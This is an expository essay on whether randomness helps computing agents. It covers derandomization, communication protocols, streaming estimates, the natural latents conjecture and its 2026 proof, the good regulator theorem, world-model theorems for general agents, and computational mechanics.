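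Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*, extended the result to programs that can go back along their list of tosses and visit each toss up to k times. After a program leaves a toss for the k-th time, it can't cross that point again, so the rest of the run stays on one side. Their simulation divides the run at such points, guesses what happens next and checks the guess with fresh coins. This takes about k² times as much memory, so for any fixed k, these programs don't need coins either. For programs that can reread their tosses without limit, the known derandomization, by Adam Klivans and Dieter van Melkebeek, assumes that a certain function is hard for circuits to compute.

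The theorem doesn't solve mazes with one-way corridors. Suppose 100 junctions stand in a row, and each has one corridor leading forward and one leading back to the entrance. A random walk needs more than 10³⁰ steps on average to get through. An estimate of the walk's chances to within a millionth can't distinguish this maze from one with no exit. An estimate with a small percentage error could, so Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026) treat such estimates as a stronger goal in *High Precision Multiplicative-Error Approximation of #SAC¹ Functions in Logspace Uniform AC¹*.

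### Why small agents still gain from coins

Hellman and Cover's randomized coin-guessing machine needed two states, while a deterministic counter needed 461. This gap is consistent with L = BPL, which concerns machines with more memory and better access to their input.

In L and BPL, memory grows with the input. A program that receives a record of a million tosses has room for several 20-bit counters, so it can count the tails and work out which of the two coins produced them without random draws. Hellman and Cover's machine has one bit of memory, however many tosses there are. The extra memory needed to replace its random draws depends on the two coins and has no upper limit, whereas L = BPL would mean that each program's memory has to grow by only a fixed factor, whatever its input.

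The theorem also relies on rereading the input. A deterministic program that tries every seed must rerun the original program from the beginning for each one, so the input must still be available. OpenAI's method also rereads the input whenever it recomputes an entry. A machine that reads each toss once and then loses it cannot use either method.

Most agents, like Hellman and Cover's machine, can't go back over their past observations. A driver can't return to the exits he has passed, and a robot with a fixed memory may run for too many years to store everything it observes. An agent that keeps a complete, searchable log of its observations is closer to the programs in L, but the log takes up storage that the definition of L doesn't count.

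### Checking that two files match

An agent may also lack part of the input because somebody else has it. Suppose two offices, in Lima and Oslo, each hold an n-bit file and want to check whether the files are identical while sending as few bits as possible. Andrew Yao introduced problems of this kind in 1979.

Without coins, the two offices must send about n bits. To see why, suppose they always exchange fewer than n bits. There are then fewer possible conversations than the 2ⁿ possible files, so there must be two different files, x and y, for which the offices have the same conversation when both hold x as when both hold y. Now suppose Lima holds x and Oslo holds y. At every turn, Lima sends what it would send if both held x, and Oslo sends what it would send if both held y. The conversation is the same again, and the offices wrongly conclude that their files match.

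With private coins, Lima and Oslo can compare fingerprints. Lima reads its file as a whole number, divides it by a random prime p, and sends Oslo p and the remainder. Oslo divides its own number by p and compares the remainders. For example, the files 10110110 and 10110010 are the numbers 182 and 178. With p = 7, the remainders are 0 and 3, so Oslo detects the difference. With p = 2, both remainders are 0, so Oslo misses the difference.

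Identical files always pass, so the only possible error is missing a mismatch, which happens only if the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. If the files have a million bits each, the difference is below 2^1,000,000, so it has fewer than a million prime factors. There are 203,280,221 primes below 2³². If Lima picks one of these at random, the chance of missing a mismatch is below 0.5%, and the message takes 64 bits.

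With shared coins, the offices need even fewer bits. Both read the same random string of n bits. Lima counts the 1s in its file at the positions where the string has a 1, then sends one bit to report whether the count is odd or even. The other office does the same count on its own file and compares the results. If the files differ, the results differ exactly half the time, for the same reason that Freivalds's check catches a wrong matrix product half the time. Twenty rounds, with a fresh string each time, leave about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a difference, however long the files are.

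| Method for files of a million bits | Bits sent | Chance of missing a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | About 1,000,000 | None |
| Private coins, one prime | 64 | Below 0.5% |
| Private coins, three primes | 192 | Below one in 8 million |
| Shared coins, 20 rounds | 20 | About one in a million |

The last method uses 20 million shared random bits, which the table doesn't count. Ilan Newman showed in 1991 how to use far fewer. By an argument like the one behind Adleman's theorem, there is a fixed list of random strings, with a length proportional to n, such that most strings on the list work for any given pair of files. Lima can pick one with private coins and send its number, which takes about log n bits. Private coins can't do much better. If c bits were enough, Lima could avoid coins by sending the probability of each of its roughly 2^c possible messages. Since a deterministic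 method needs about n bits, c must be at least about log n.

The offices can't keep using the same string. Any fixed set of 20 odd-or-even checks gives the same results for very many different files, and someone who knew the checks could alter a file without changing the results. A fixed rule would be enough if every bit of both files came from a fair coin, because comparing the first 20 bits would then miss a difference only about once in a million times. But two copies of a file usually differ in only a few places, if at all, and those may be anywhere, so comparing the first 20 bits could easily miss them.

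The assumption that a program can read the whole input does not hold here. A program that could read both files would compare them bit by bit, storing little more than a 20-bit position.

### Counting visitors in one pass

A website's owner wants to know how many different people visited the site this year. There are n possible visitors, and their ID numbers arrive in a stream that the program reads only once. A deterministic program can keep one bit for each possible visitor, which takes 125 megabytes if n is a billion.

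A randomized program can typically estimate the number of distinct visitors to within about 3% using about 8 kilobytes of memory. Before the stream begins, it randomly picks a hash function that assigns each identity number a random-looking value between 0 and 1. It then stores only the 1,000 smallest values it has seen. Repeat visits make no difference, because the same person always gets the same value. If the 1,000th smallest value is 0.0005, about 1,000 visitors fall in the lowest 0.05% of the range, so there were about 2 million in all.

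In 1996 Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy proved that a deterministic program needs memory proportional to n, the number of possible visitors, if its estimate of how many different people visited a website must always be within 10%. Their proof uses a collection of groups, each containing a quarter of all possible visitors, in which any two groups share at most half their members. The number of groups grows exponentially with n, so if the program's memory is too small, two groups, F and G, must leave it in the same state. Suppose everyone in F visits next. If F also came first, there were n/4 different visitors, but if G came first, there were at least 3n/8. The program gives the same estimate in both cases, and no number is within 10% of both. Coins help only because an estimate is enough, since an exact count takes memory proportional to n even with coins.

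Unlike the coin-guessing machine, this program draws all its random bits at the start and has room to store them. By the averaging argument, some fixed hash function would therefore do as well for any known distribution of streams. The random bits protect the program against the worst stream, such as one from somebody who would know a fixed hash function and send only visitors with high values. The coin-guessing machine, which can't store its draws, gains from randomness even without an opponent.

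If the website kept a log, a deterministic program that could reread it could count the visitors exactly with very little memory. It would go through the log and count each entry whose identity number didn't appear earlier. For a log of 10 million entries, the program would store two positions and a counter in 72 bits, but it may have to make 50 trillion comparisons.

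## Whether shared concepts can be deterministic: natural latents

The offices in Lima and Oslo could compare their files because both used the same format, but two agents that observe the same world may store what they learn in very different forms. If two cakes come out burnt, a cook may conclude that the oven runs hot, while an engineer may suspect the thermostat. Each explanation is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains patterns among observed ones. In *Natural Latents* (2025), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when an agent can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of another agent's.

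A shared concept might contain some randomness that no observation can determine. Their work raised the question of whether a deterministic concept could always do nearly as well, and the answer was unclear for over a year.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between a bag of numbered red balls and a bag of numbered blue balls, draws a ball, puts it back and draws again from the same bag. X is the first ball, Y is the second and Λ is the colour of the bag. Once an agent knows Λ, seeing the first ball doesn't help it predict the second, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. Either ball alone reveals Λ, which they call redundancy. A variable with both properties is a natural latent.

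Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X and Y, and each has a latent with the mediation property. If Alice's latent Λ is natural, Bob's latent determines it, even if he thinks about the world quite differently. This is because Alice can calculate Λ from X with some function f, or from Y with some function g, so f(X) always equals g(Y). Given any value of Bob's latent, X and Y are independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are independent too. But f(X) and g(Y) are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has one possible value. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Λ.

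Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X as his latent, because X gives no further information about Y once X is known, and he could use Y for the same reason. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if it can be determined from X alone and also from Y alone, which is the redundancy property.

If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so they are the same variable with different labels, such as "red" and "blue" for Alice and 1 and 2 for Bob.

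### The deterministic and stochastic versions

Real concepts rarely have these properties exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. H(Λ | X) is the average number of bits needed to specify Λ for someone who knows X. I(X; Y | Λ) is the average number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who knows Λ. A deterministic natural latent with error ε satisfies

I(X; Y | Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ | X) ≤ ε and H(Λ | Y) ≤ ε.

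A stochastic natural latent has a weaker form of redundancy:

I(X; Y | Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ; Y | X) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X | Y) ≤ ε.

Here an agent that has seen one part of the world learns little more about Λ from the other part, but may still be uncertain about Λ after seeing both. For example, suppose Alice's latent consists of the colour of the bag and the result of an unrelated die roll. All three stochastic errors are zero, because neither ball gives any information about the die. The deterministic redundancy errors are log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

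This noise prevents exact translation. If Bob's latent is the colour together with a roll of his own die, both latents satisfy the stochastic conditions perfectly, but neither determines the other. An earlier paper, also called *Natural Latents*, used the stochastic version and could guarantee only that Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's. Bob can roll a die to produce a variable with the right probabilities, but he can't recover what Alice rolled. Wentworth and Lorell wrote in their online introduction to the later paper that the stochastic version had put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything.

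The deterministic guarantee also holds approximately when the latents have small errors. If Bob's latent has a mediation error of ε₁ and Alice's has redundancy errors of at most ε₂, then someone who knows Bob's latent needs at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits to specify Alice's. An earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, derives that any two deterministic natural latents for the same X and Y are the same up to relabelling, apart from a few bits of error.

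### A coin tossed in two batches

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000. Before she starts, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias is a perfect mediator, because once you know it, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second.

The bias does less well on redundancy. The first batch gives Carol about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second adds 0.5 bits. The bias therefore has stochastic errors of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, a total of 1 bit. Longer batches don't reduce this total, because doubling the number of tosses always narrows her estimate by a factor of √2, but they do make it smaller relative to everything the batches reveal.

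The exact bias fails the deterministic conditions by a wide margin. Even if it were rounded to three decimal places, Carol would need 5.6 more bits to determine it after seeing a batch, and with unlimited decimal places the error is infinite. Wentworth and Lorell instead use a coarser variable, the median of the first batch, which shows whether most of the tosses were heads. The second batch predicts this median with an error of only 0.058 bits, and the medians of the two batches disagree only about 1.8% of the time. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the bias must then determine the first batch's median to within about 0.12 bits.

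But the median is a poor mediator. Someone who knows only that the first batch was mostly heads can still learn a great deal about the second from the exact count. Carol can improve on it by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal bands and recording which band the first batch's share of heads falls in:

| Bands | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
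| 4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

A variable with few bands leaves out much of what the batches have in common, but with many bands, the second batch often isn't enough to determine which band the first one fell in. With sixteen bands, the total is close to the exact bias's total of 1 bit.

The errors nearly vanish if the coin can have only two biases. If it is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 40% of the time, 1,000 tosses leave at most a billionth of a bit of uncertainty about which it is. The coin's bias is then a very good natural latent in both versions.

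### Does removing the noise always work?

If a stochastic natural latent has no error, a deterministic one exists too. The possible pairs of X and Y must then fall into separate blocks, like the red pairs and the blue pairs, with X and Y independent within each block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and an agent can discard anything else in the stochastic latent as noise.

With errors, there may be no clean blocks. Suppose a hidden light is on or off with equal probability, and two sensors each report it wrongly 5% of the time. The state of the light is a perfect mediator, and its two redundancy errors are 0.167 bits each, for a total of 0.333. The best deterministic latent is a copy of one sensor's reading. It also mediates perfectly, but the other sensor leaves 0.453 bits of it uncertain. A constant latent has an error of 0.547 bits.

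*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes two older measures that correspond to redundancy and mediation. Gács and Körner measured the most information a variable can contain if X alone and Y alone each determine it. Wyner measured the least information a mediator can carry about X and Y. For the two sensors, the first measure is zero and the second is 0.88 bits, which is how much information the state of the light carries about them. The two measures are equal if and only if the common part of X and Y explains all the dependence between them, as the colour of the bag does.

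In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one with a comparable error. They would have accepted an error two or three times as large. Four months later, they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where the error is at most nine times as large.

### The proof that failed

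A reader of that post illustrated the theorem with a foggy mirror and goose pimples, both of which depend on the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the mirror from checking their skin for goose pimples. If the mirror fogs at about the temperatures that cause goose pimples, someone who has seen the mirror also learns little more about the temperature from their skin. But neither observation reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a stochastic latent.

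The proof started by replacing the temperature with a random draw from its probability distribution given the state of the mirror. Given the mirror, this "resampled" temperature is independent of the skin, so one of its redundancy errors is zero. An earlier result, "resampling conserves redundancy", was supposed to keep the other errors small.

Next, Wentworth and Lorell considered a Pareto-optimal latent, one for which no change can reduce an error without increasing another. They showed that if such a latent still has no redundancy error on the mirror's side, any two of its values that can occur with the same state of the mirror must give the same predictions, so merging them loses nothing. Once all such values are merged, each state of the mirror allows only one value, so the latent is deterministic. In the example, it would probably have two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror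 fogs and one for the rest.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that resampling doesn't always conserve redundancy, contrary to an earlier proof. That proof used an approximation that can fail when almost all the probability is on one outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had seen such cases in their own numerical tests, but attributed them to rounding errors.

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose there are two fire alarms. In any hour, there is a fire with probability c, which sets off both alarms, and each alarm also has probability c of ringing alone by mistake. The latent is whether there is a fire. When one alarm rings, a fire and a false alarm are equally likely, and checking the other alarm shows which it is. This gives a redundancy error of 2c bits for each alarm.

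To resample the latent from the first alarm, the agent tosses a fair coin whenever that alarm rings and records a fire on heads. It will sometimes record a fire when the second alarm is silent, which would seem almost impossible to someone who observed only the second alarm. When c is one in a million, resampling raises the error from 2c to about 11c. When c is one in a trillion, the error rises to about 21c. The ratio of the new error to the old keeps growing as fires become rarer, so no constant factor bounds it.

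The alarm example doesn't refute the conjecture. There is a fire exactly when both alarms ring, so the original latent is a deterministic function of both observations, and its deterministic errors equal its stochastic errors. The mistake in the proof was to restrict the search to functions of one observation.

Harwood and Gillen also used functions of both observations in their attempts to repair the proof. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* shows that any latent Λ = f(X, Y) has redundancy errors of at most H(Y | X) and H(X | Y). Once X is known, specifying Y takes H(Y | X) bits and also determines Λ, so specifying Λ alone can't take more.

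*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* compared several simple candidates in January 2026. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X; Y). A copy of X has only the error H(X | Y), and a copy of Y has only H(Y | X). So a deterministic latent can always achieve the smallest of these three errors. But the conjecture requires an error that is small whenever the stochastic error is small, and the smallest of these three need not be.

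### The proof that worked

Lorell announced a new proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. It shows that there is a constant C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values, some deterministic function Γ of the pair satisfies

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C × [I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; Y | X) + I(Λ; X | Y)]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the right side is C times the total stochastic error of Λ. For the light and its sensors, the two totals are 0.453 and 0.333, a ratio of 1.36.

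The proof is in Lean, and Lorell declined to write it out in prose, calling it unsuitable "for even impolite human company". Another researcher had already written a separate formal statement of the conjecture, and a short addition to Lorell's code proves that version too.

Lorell's constant was 1,771. Readers of his announcement lowered it to 698, 517 and 96, using language models for much of the work. Alexis Olson combined several people's contributions into a proof that brought it below 7. Lorell had guessed from numerical tests that the best constant was about 1.84, but a later calculation in exact arithmetic found a case where the ratio is above 2. The best constant therefore lies between 2 and 7.

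The size of C matters because simple candidates already limit the error. If X and Y each have two possible values, the better of a constant and a copy of X has a total error of at most half a bit. The theorem improves on that only if the total stochastic error is below 0.0003 bits with C = 1,771, or below 0.07 bits with C = 7. For Carol's two batches, the theorem guarantees a total error of at most 7 bits, while a constant achieves 3.9 and the sixteen bands achieve 1.3. The theorem's bound would fall below the constant's error only with batches of at least about 75,000 tosses.

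The main idea is harder to see in the new proof than in the failed one. The version that reached 698 relies on maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any numerical function of X can have with any numerical function of Y. It is 1 for the balls, whose colours always match, and 0.81 for the two sensors. Maximal correlation applies to two observations at a time, but a separate Lean proof covers any number, with a bound that depends on how many there are. Lorell still wanted a simpler proof that shows how to construct the deterministic latent.

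The theorem limits the sum of the errors, and one natural way to strengthen it fails. A reader wanted a deterministic latent whose mediation error is no higher than the stochastic latent's, and whose redundancy error is at most some fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. Another reader posted a counterexample by the language model Claude Opus 5, and it also works for the two sensors. In the sensor version, the stochastic latent copies the first sensor's reading 1% of the time, decided by an independent draw, and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error is 0.0045 bits, and its mediation error is slightly below the constant's 0.547 bits, which rules out the constant. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.453 bits, a hundred times the stochastic latent's. If the latent copied the reading 0.1% of the time, the ratio would be a thousand, and it keeps growing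 as copying becomes rarer, so no fixed multiple is large enough.

The random latent uses a coin to mix two deterministic latents so that one error exactly meets its limit. The weather station likewise needed a coin to mix two fixed actions, because it could not otherwise send half the time on average. When only the total of the errors matters, mixing doesn't help, because the better of the two deterministic latents has a total no higher than the mixture's.

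### Existence and computation

A latent is deterministic if the observations determine its value, whether or not the agent makes random draws. Carol can track the exact bias, a stochastic latent, just by counting heads and tails. An agent could also estimate a deterministic latent, such as the band that contains the first batch's share of heads, from a random sample of the tosses. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent can remove the randomness from its updates. The limited-memory machine that guesses which coin it is watching still needs random state changes, even though the type of coin is an almost perfect deterministic latent for long batches.

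The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way to find Γ. An agent could check every way of grouping the possible pairs of observations, but if X and Y have four values each, the 16 pairs can be grouped in more than ten billion ways. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a method that doesn't need a candidate in advance. The method redraws all the observed variables at once, each from its probabilities given the others, and uses the redrawn values as the latent. Carol would draw a new first batch based on the second, and a new second batch based on the first. The new batches contain information about the bias but also a lot of noise, so the latent is stochastic and the agent would still have to remove the noise.

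Related problems are hard even for an agent that knows all the probabilities. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to compute either the least information a mediator can carry about X and Y or the least entropy it can have. The result doesn't directly cover natural latents, which must also satisfy redundancy, but it shows that optimization can be hard even when mediation is the only condition.

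An agent also doesn't have to represent a natural latent just because one exists. Bob could store all 2,000 of Carol's tosses and never calculate a band or a bias. Wentworth and Lorell expect agents with limited bandwidth to converge on natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that contains all the information one part of the world provides about another. They offer this as an intuition, whereas the good regulator theorem is an attempt to prove that a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls.

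## World models: predicting, generating and regulating

The good regulator theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). The main step of its proof removes randomness from the regulator's choice of action.

### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a system in state S and a regulator that takes action R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by the entropy H(Z), given here in bits.

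Suppose a greenhouse gets sunny and cloudy days equally often. Opening the vents makes it mild on a sunny day and cold on a cloudy one, while shutting them makes it hot on a sunny day and mild on a cloudy one. If a gardener opens the vents on sunny days and shuts them on cloudy ones, the greenhouse is mild every day, so the entropy of its temperature is zero. If he instead tosses a fair coin on cloudy days to decide whether to open them, the greenhouse is mild three days in four and cold one day in four, and the entropy is 0.81 bits.

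The general argument uses the fact that entropy is concave. For two different distributions p and q, and any t between 0 and 1,

H(t p + (1 − t) q) > t H(p) + (1 − t) H(q).

Suppose in some state the regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Let p be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took the first action in that state, and q the distribution if it always took the second. The random regulator's entropy is above the average of H(p) and H(q), so at least one of the two fixed choices gives lower entropy. If both actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can fix either one without changing the entropy. Making a fixed choice in every state leaves a regulator whose action is a deterministic function of S. Icard's convexity condition, under which a mixture is never worth more than its best component, holds here if the value of a strategy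 is minus its entropy.

Conant and Ashby call the resulting function from states to actions a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators may be just as successful but consider them unnecessarily complex.

This is a very weak sense of "model". If an air conditioner could keep the greenhouse mild in any weather, the simplest regulator would leave it on every day, and this constant rule would count as a model of the weather. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator has direct access to the system's state, so even a regulator that copied its input to its output could count as a model.

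Low entropy can also be a bad goal. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clear the garbage succeeds only some of the time, while one that does nothing leaves the streets filthy every day, which is a lower-entropy outcome. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means good at keeping the outcome regular.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the entropy version to regulators that see the state imperfectly and to outcomes that are partly random. The concavity argument still works because the overall distribution of outcomes remains linear in the regulator's probabilities. It again shows that the regulator doesn't need randomness, but this does not by itself show that the regulator contains a model.

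### A memory that has to be a model

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory. The regulator makes a first observation, stores something about it, and then makes a second observation that determines which decision it faces. By then it no longer has access to the first observation.

For example, a shopkeeper studies the evening sky and writes herself a note. In the morning somebody offers her a bet on rain, and she must decide using only the note. If the offer is always an even bet, one bit is enough, because she only needs to know whether the chance of rain is above one half. If the offer is instead a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and its price could be anything between 0 and 1, she needs the probability itself. At a price of 0.305, she should buy the ticket if the chance of rain is 31% but not if it is 30%.

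Wentworth proves that if the possible decisions are varied enough, the smallest memory that always allows the best decision is equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's state, given the first observation. If the memory is a note written each evening, evenings with different chances of rain need different notes, because the best choice in at least one possible decision differs between them. Using different notes for evenings with the same chance would waste storage.

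This memory is a belief state, so the shopkeeper can calculate it without randomness. The result depends on optimal decisions, a penalty on storage and a wide range of possible tasks. If any of these is missing, the memory can contain less or more than the full distribution.

### General agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also uses a wide range of tasks, but doesn't look inside the agent. It studies agents that accept goals with up to n stages, such as reaching the kitchen and then the front door. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The paper shows that watching what such an agent does when given different goals is enough to work out approximately how its environment behaves.

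The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose each push by a robot opens a sticky door with probability P = 0.7. The robot succeeds if it presses the left button and the door then opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or if it presses the right button and the door then opens more than k times. A perfect agent presses the right button when k is 69 or less and the left button when k is 70 or more. An observer who tries every k will see the agent change buttons at k = 70 and estimate P as 0.7, without watching the door.

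For less than perfect agents, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.069 for n = 100 and 0.007 for n = 10,000. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no model, because its policy can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

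In a test of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which made the theorem's guarantee useless. But the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A policy for a single goal holds much less information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about its environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while the environment has 2,000 transition probabilities. Determining those probabilities requires policies for many goals.

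Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, which the agent may not use to plan. They also criticize Conant and Ashby for treating a deterministic policy as evidence of a model, since a policy that always takes the same action is also deterministic.

### Agents that randomize

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent is deterministic and observes the environment fully. An agent that chooses at random could in principle meet the theorem's requirement without knowing the environment. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the door and presses a button at random. One of the two bets must come true, so the agent wins half the time. Even the best possible agent can't win more than every time, so the random agent satisfies the requirement with δ = 1/2. A deterministic agent can't satisfy the same requirement without knowing something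 about the door, because it must choose the likelier bet whenever that bet's probability is above 2/3. The other bet would then be less than half as likely to win.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the coin cannot help any further than this. For any δ below 1/2, an observer can still recover the transition probabilities by noting which button the agent is more likely to press. The estimate is less precise when δ is close to 1/2. With 100 pushes of the door, its error bound is 0.07 for δ = 0.1, 0.11 for δ = 0.4 and 0.16 for δ = 0.49. Cifuentes compares randomized agents to randomized primality tests, which need less mathematical insight than deterministic ones.

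The theorem also extends to agents that can't see the true state, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. The goals have no deadline, so the robot only has to choose the right button at the start and can then wander at random until it has pushed the door 100 times. The goals also refer to the true state, so the robot might achieve one without being able to tell. If they referred to its observations instead, and every state looked the same, the robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment.

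Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, deals with hidden states more directly by using bets on future observations. His agents can randomize and need to do well only on average. Suppose an event has probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, and the latest observation is the same in both. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet on the event with the same probability q in each. Its average chance of winning is

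½ [0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)] + ½ [0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)] = 0.5

for every q. An agent that remembered the difference would win 80% of the time, so the forgetful one loses 37.5% of the achievable success rate, with or without a coin. In the problem of Singh and colleagues, a coin saved a forgetful agent from getting stuck. Here the agent's bet doesn't affect what happens next, so the coin gains nothing.

An agent's choices on even bets show only whether it thinks an event is more likely than not. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between the event and lotteries with different known chances, which work much like the shopkeeper's ticket prices. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. He also shows that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember no more than they need, their memories are the same up to relabelling,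 as with two natural latents.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose a delivery robot works in two warehouses that have identical-looking junctions, and it should turn left at the junction in one warehouse and right in the other. It always reaches the junction at step 10, the correct turn earns 1 more reward than the wrong one, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot's total expected discounted reward is within 0.05 of the best possible in both warehouses, some test of its memory at the junction must give a positive result at least 71 percentage points more often in one warehouse than in the other.

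Nayebi and Yamin et al. both define memory as a function of the agent's history. Their theorems show what a good memory must distinguish, but don't compare random memories with deterministic ones.

### A generator can be smaller than a predictor

That comparison is easier in computational mechanics, which studies the smallest machines that can predict or produce a given stream of data. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* uses this field to reinterpret Conant and Ashby's work.

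Suppose a photocopier has a roller that is either in place or loose. When the roller is in place, every page prints, but each page has an even chance of knocking the roller loose. When it is loose, each page is equally likely to print or jam, and clearing a jam puts the roller back in place. An observer sees only whether each page prints or jams.

The copier is a version of the "simple nonunifilar source". A machine is unifilar if its present state and its latest output always determine its next state. The copier isn't unifilar, because after a page prints with the roller in place, the roller may or may not have come loose.

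A simulator needs two internal states and a coin to generate a realistic sequence of prints and jams. Predicting whether the next page will jam is harder. Right after a jam, the roller is certainly in place. If n pages have printed since then, it could have come loose during any of them or not at all. These n + 1 possibilities are equally likely, so the roller is loose with probability n/(n + 1), and the next page jams with probability n/(2(n + 1)).

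| Pages printed since the last jam | Chance the roller is loose | Chance the next page jams | How often this occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 25% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 18.8% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 10/11 | 5/11 | 0.3% |

Every value of n gives a different prediction, so a perfect predictor needs infinitely many states. It updates its state deterministically, adding one to n after each printed page and resetting n to zero after a jam. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) puts the average information in the predictor's state at about 2.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two-state generator.

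Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, define the perfect predictor for any such process, called an ε-machine. Each of its states groups all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), the ε-machine stores less information than any other optimal predictor. The copier is a mild case because its predictor's states can be numbered. Processes from nonunifilar machines typically need an uncountable infinity of predictive states, according to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020).

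Random updates can't make an optimal predictor smaller. Suppose a predictor uses coin tosses to update its memory, and two different pasts can lead to the same memory value m. The predictor makes the same forecast from m in either case. If the forecast is always right, both pasts must give the same probabilities for the future, so they belong to the same state of the ε-machine. Each memory value therefore determines the ε-machine's state, and the random predictor must store at least as much information as the ε-machine. Storing the coin tosses as well takes up memory without improving the forecast.

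A technician who tried to predict jams with the two-state generator would do badly. Suppose he keeps one bit for "in place" or "loose", resets it after a jam, and tosses a coin after each printed page to decide whether to change it to "loose". After one page, the bit is "loose" half the time, which is the right proportion, but he forecasts a jam with probability 0 or 1/2 when the right answer is 1/4. After two pages, the bit is "loose" with probability 3/4 instead of 2/3, because he tosses the coin without using the evidence from the printed pages. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) explains that predicting with such a machine requires a weighted mixture over its states. For the copier, those weights are the belief state, and storing them requires the infinite counter again.

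The proof covers only perfect prediction. Randomness can still help a predictor with a small, fixed memory, as it did for Hellman and Cover's coin-guessing machine. For the copier, a deterministic counter that stops at nine works well. It has ten states and gives the exact chance of a jam about 99% of the time. The rest of the time, the true chance is between 0.45 and 0.5, so a fixed forecast in that range is off by less than 0.05.

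*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies the distinction to simulated environments for testing AI agents before release. The simulator only has to generate observations, so it can use a small machine with random hidden states. Researchers who want to know what an agent could learn about the environment need a predictive model instead. The paper proves that any world model an agent can compute from its experience as it goes along can be reduced to a version of the ε-machine that includes actions.

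### Belief states in transformers

A trained neural network could track beliefs in the same way. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues tested this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by simple machines with hidden states. One machine had three hidden states and emitted three different tokens.

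Suppose such a machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85. An observer who starts with no idea of the state should give state A a probability of 0.85 after one A and 0.97 after two. Each longer sequence gives another set of three probabilities. The possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

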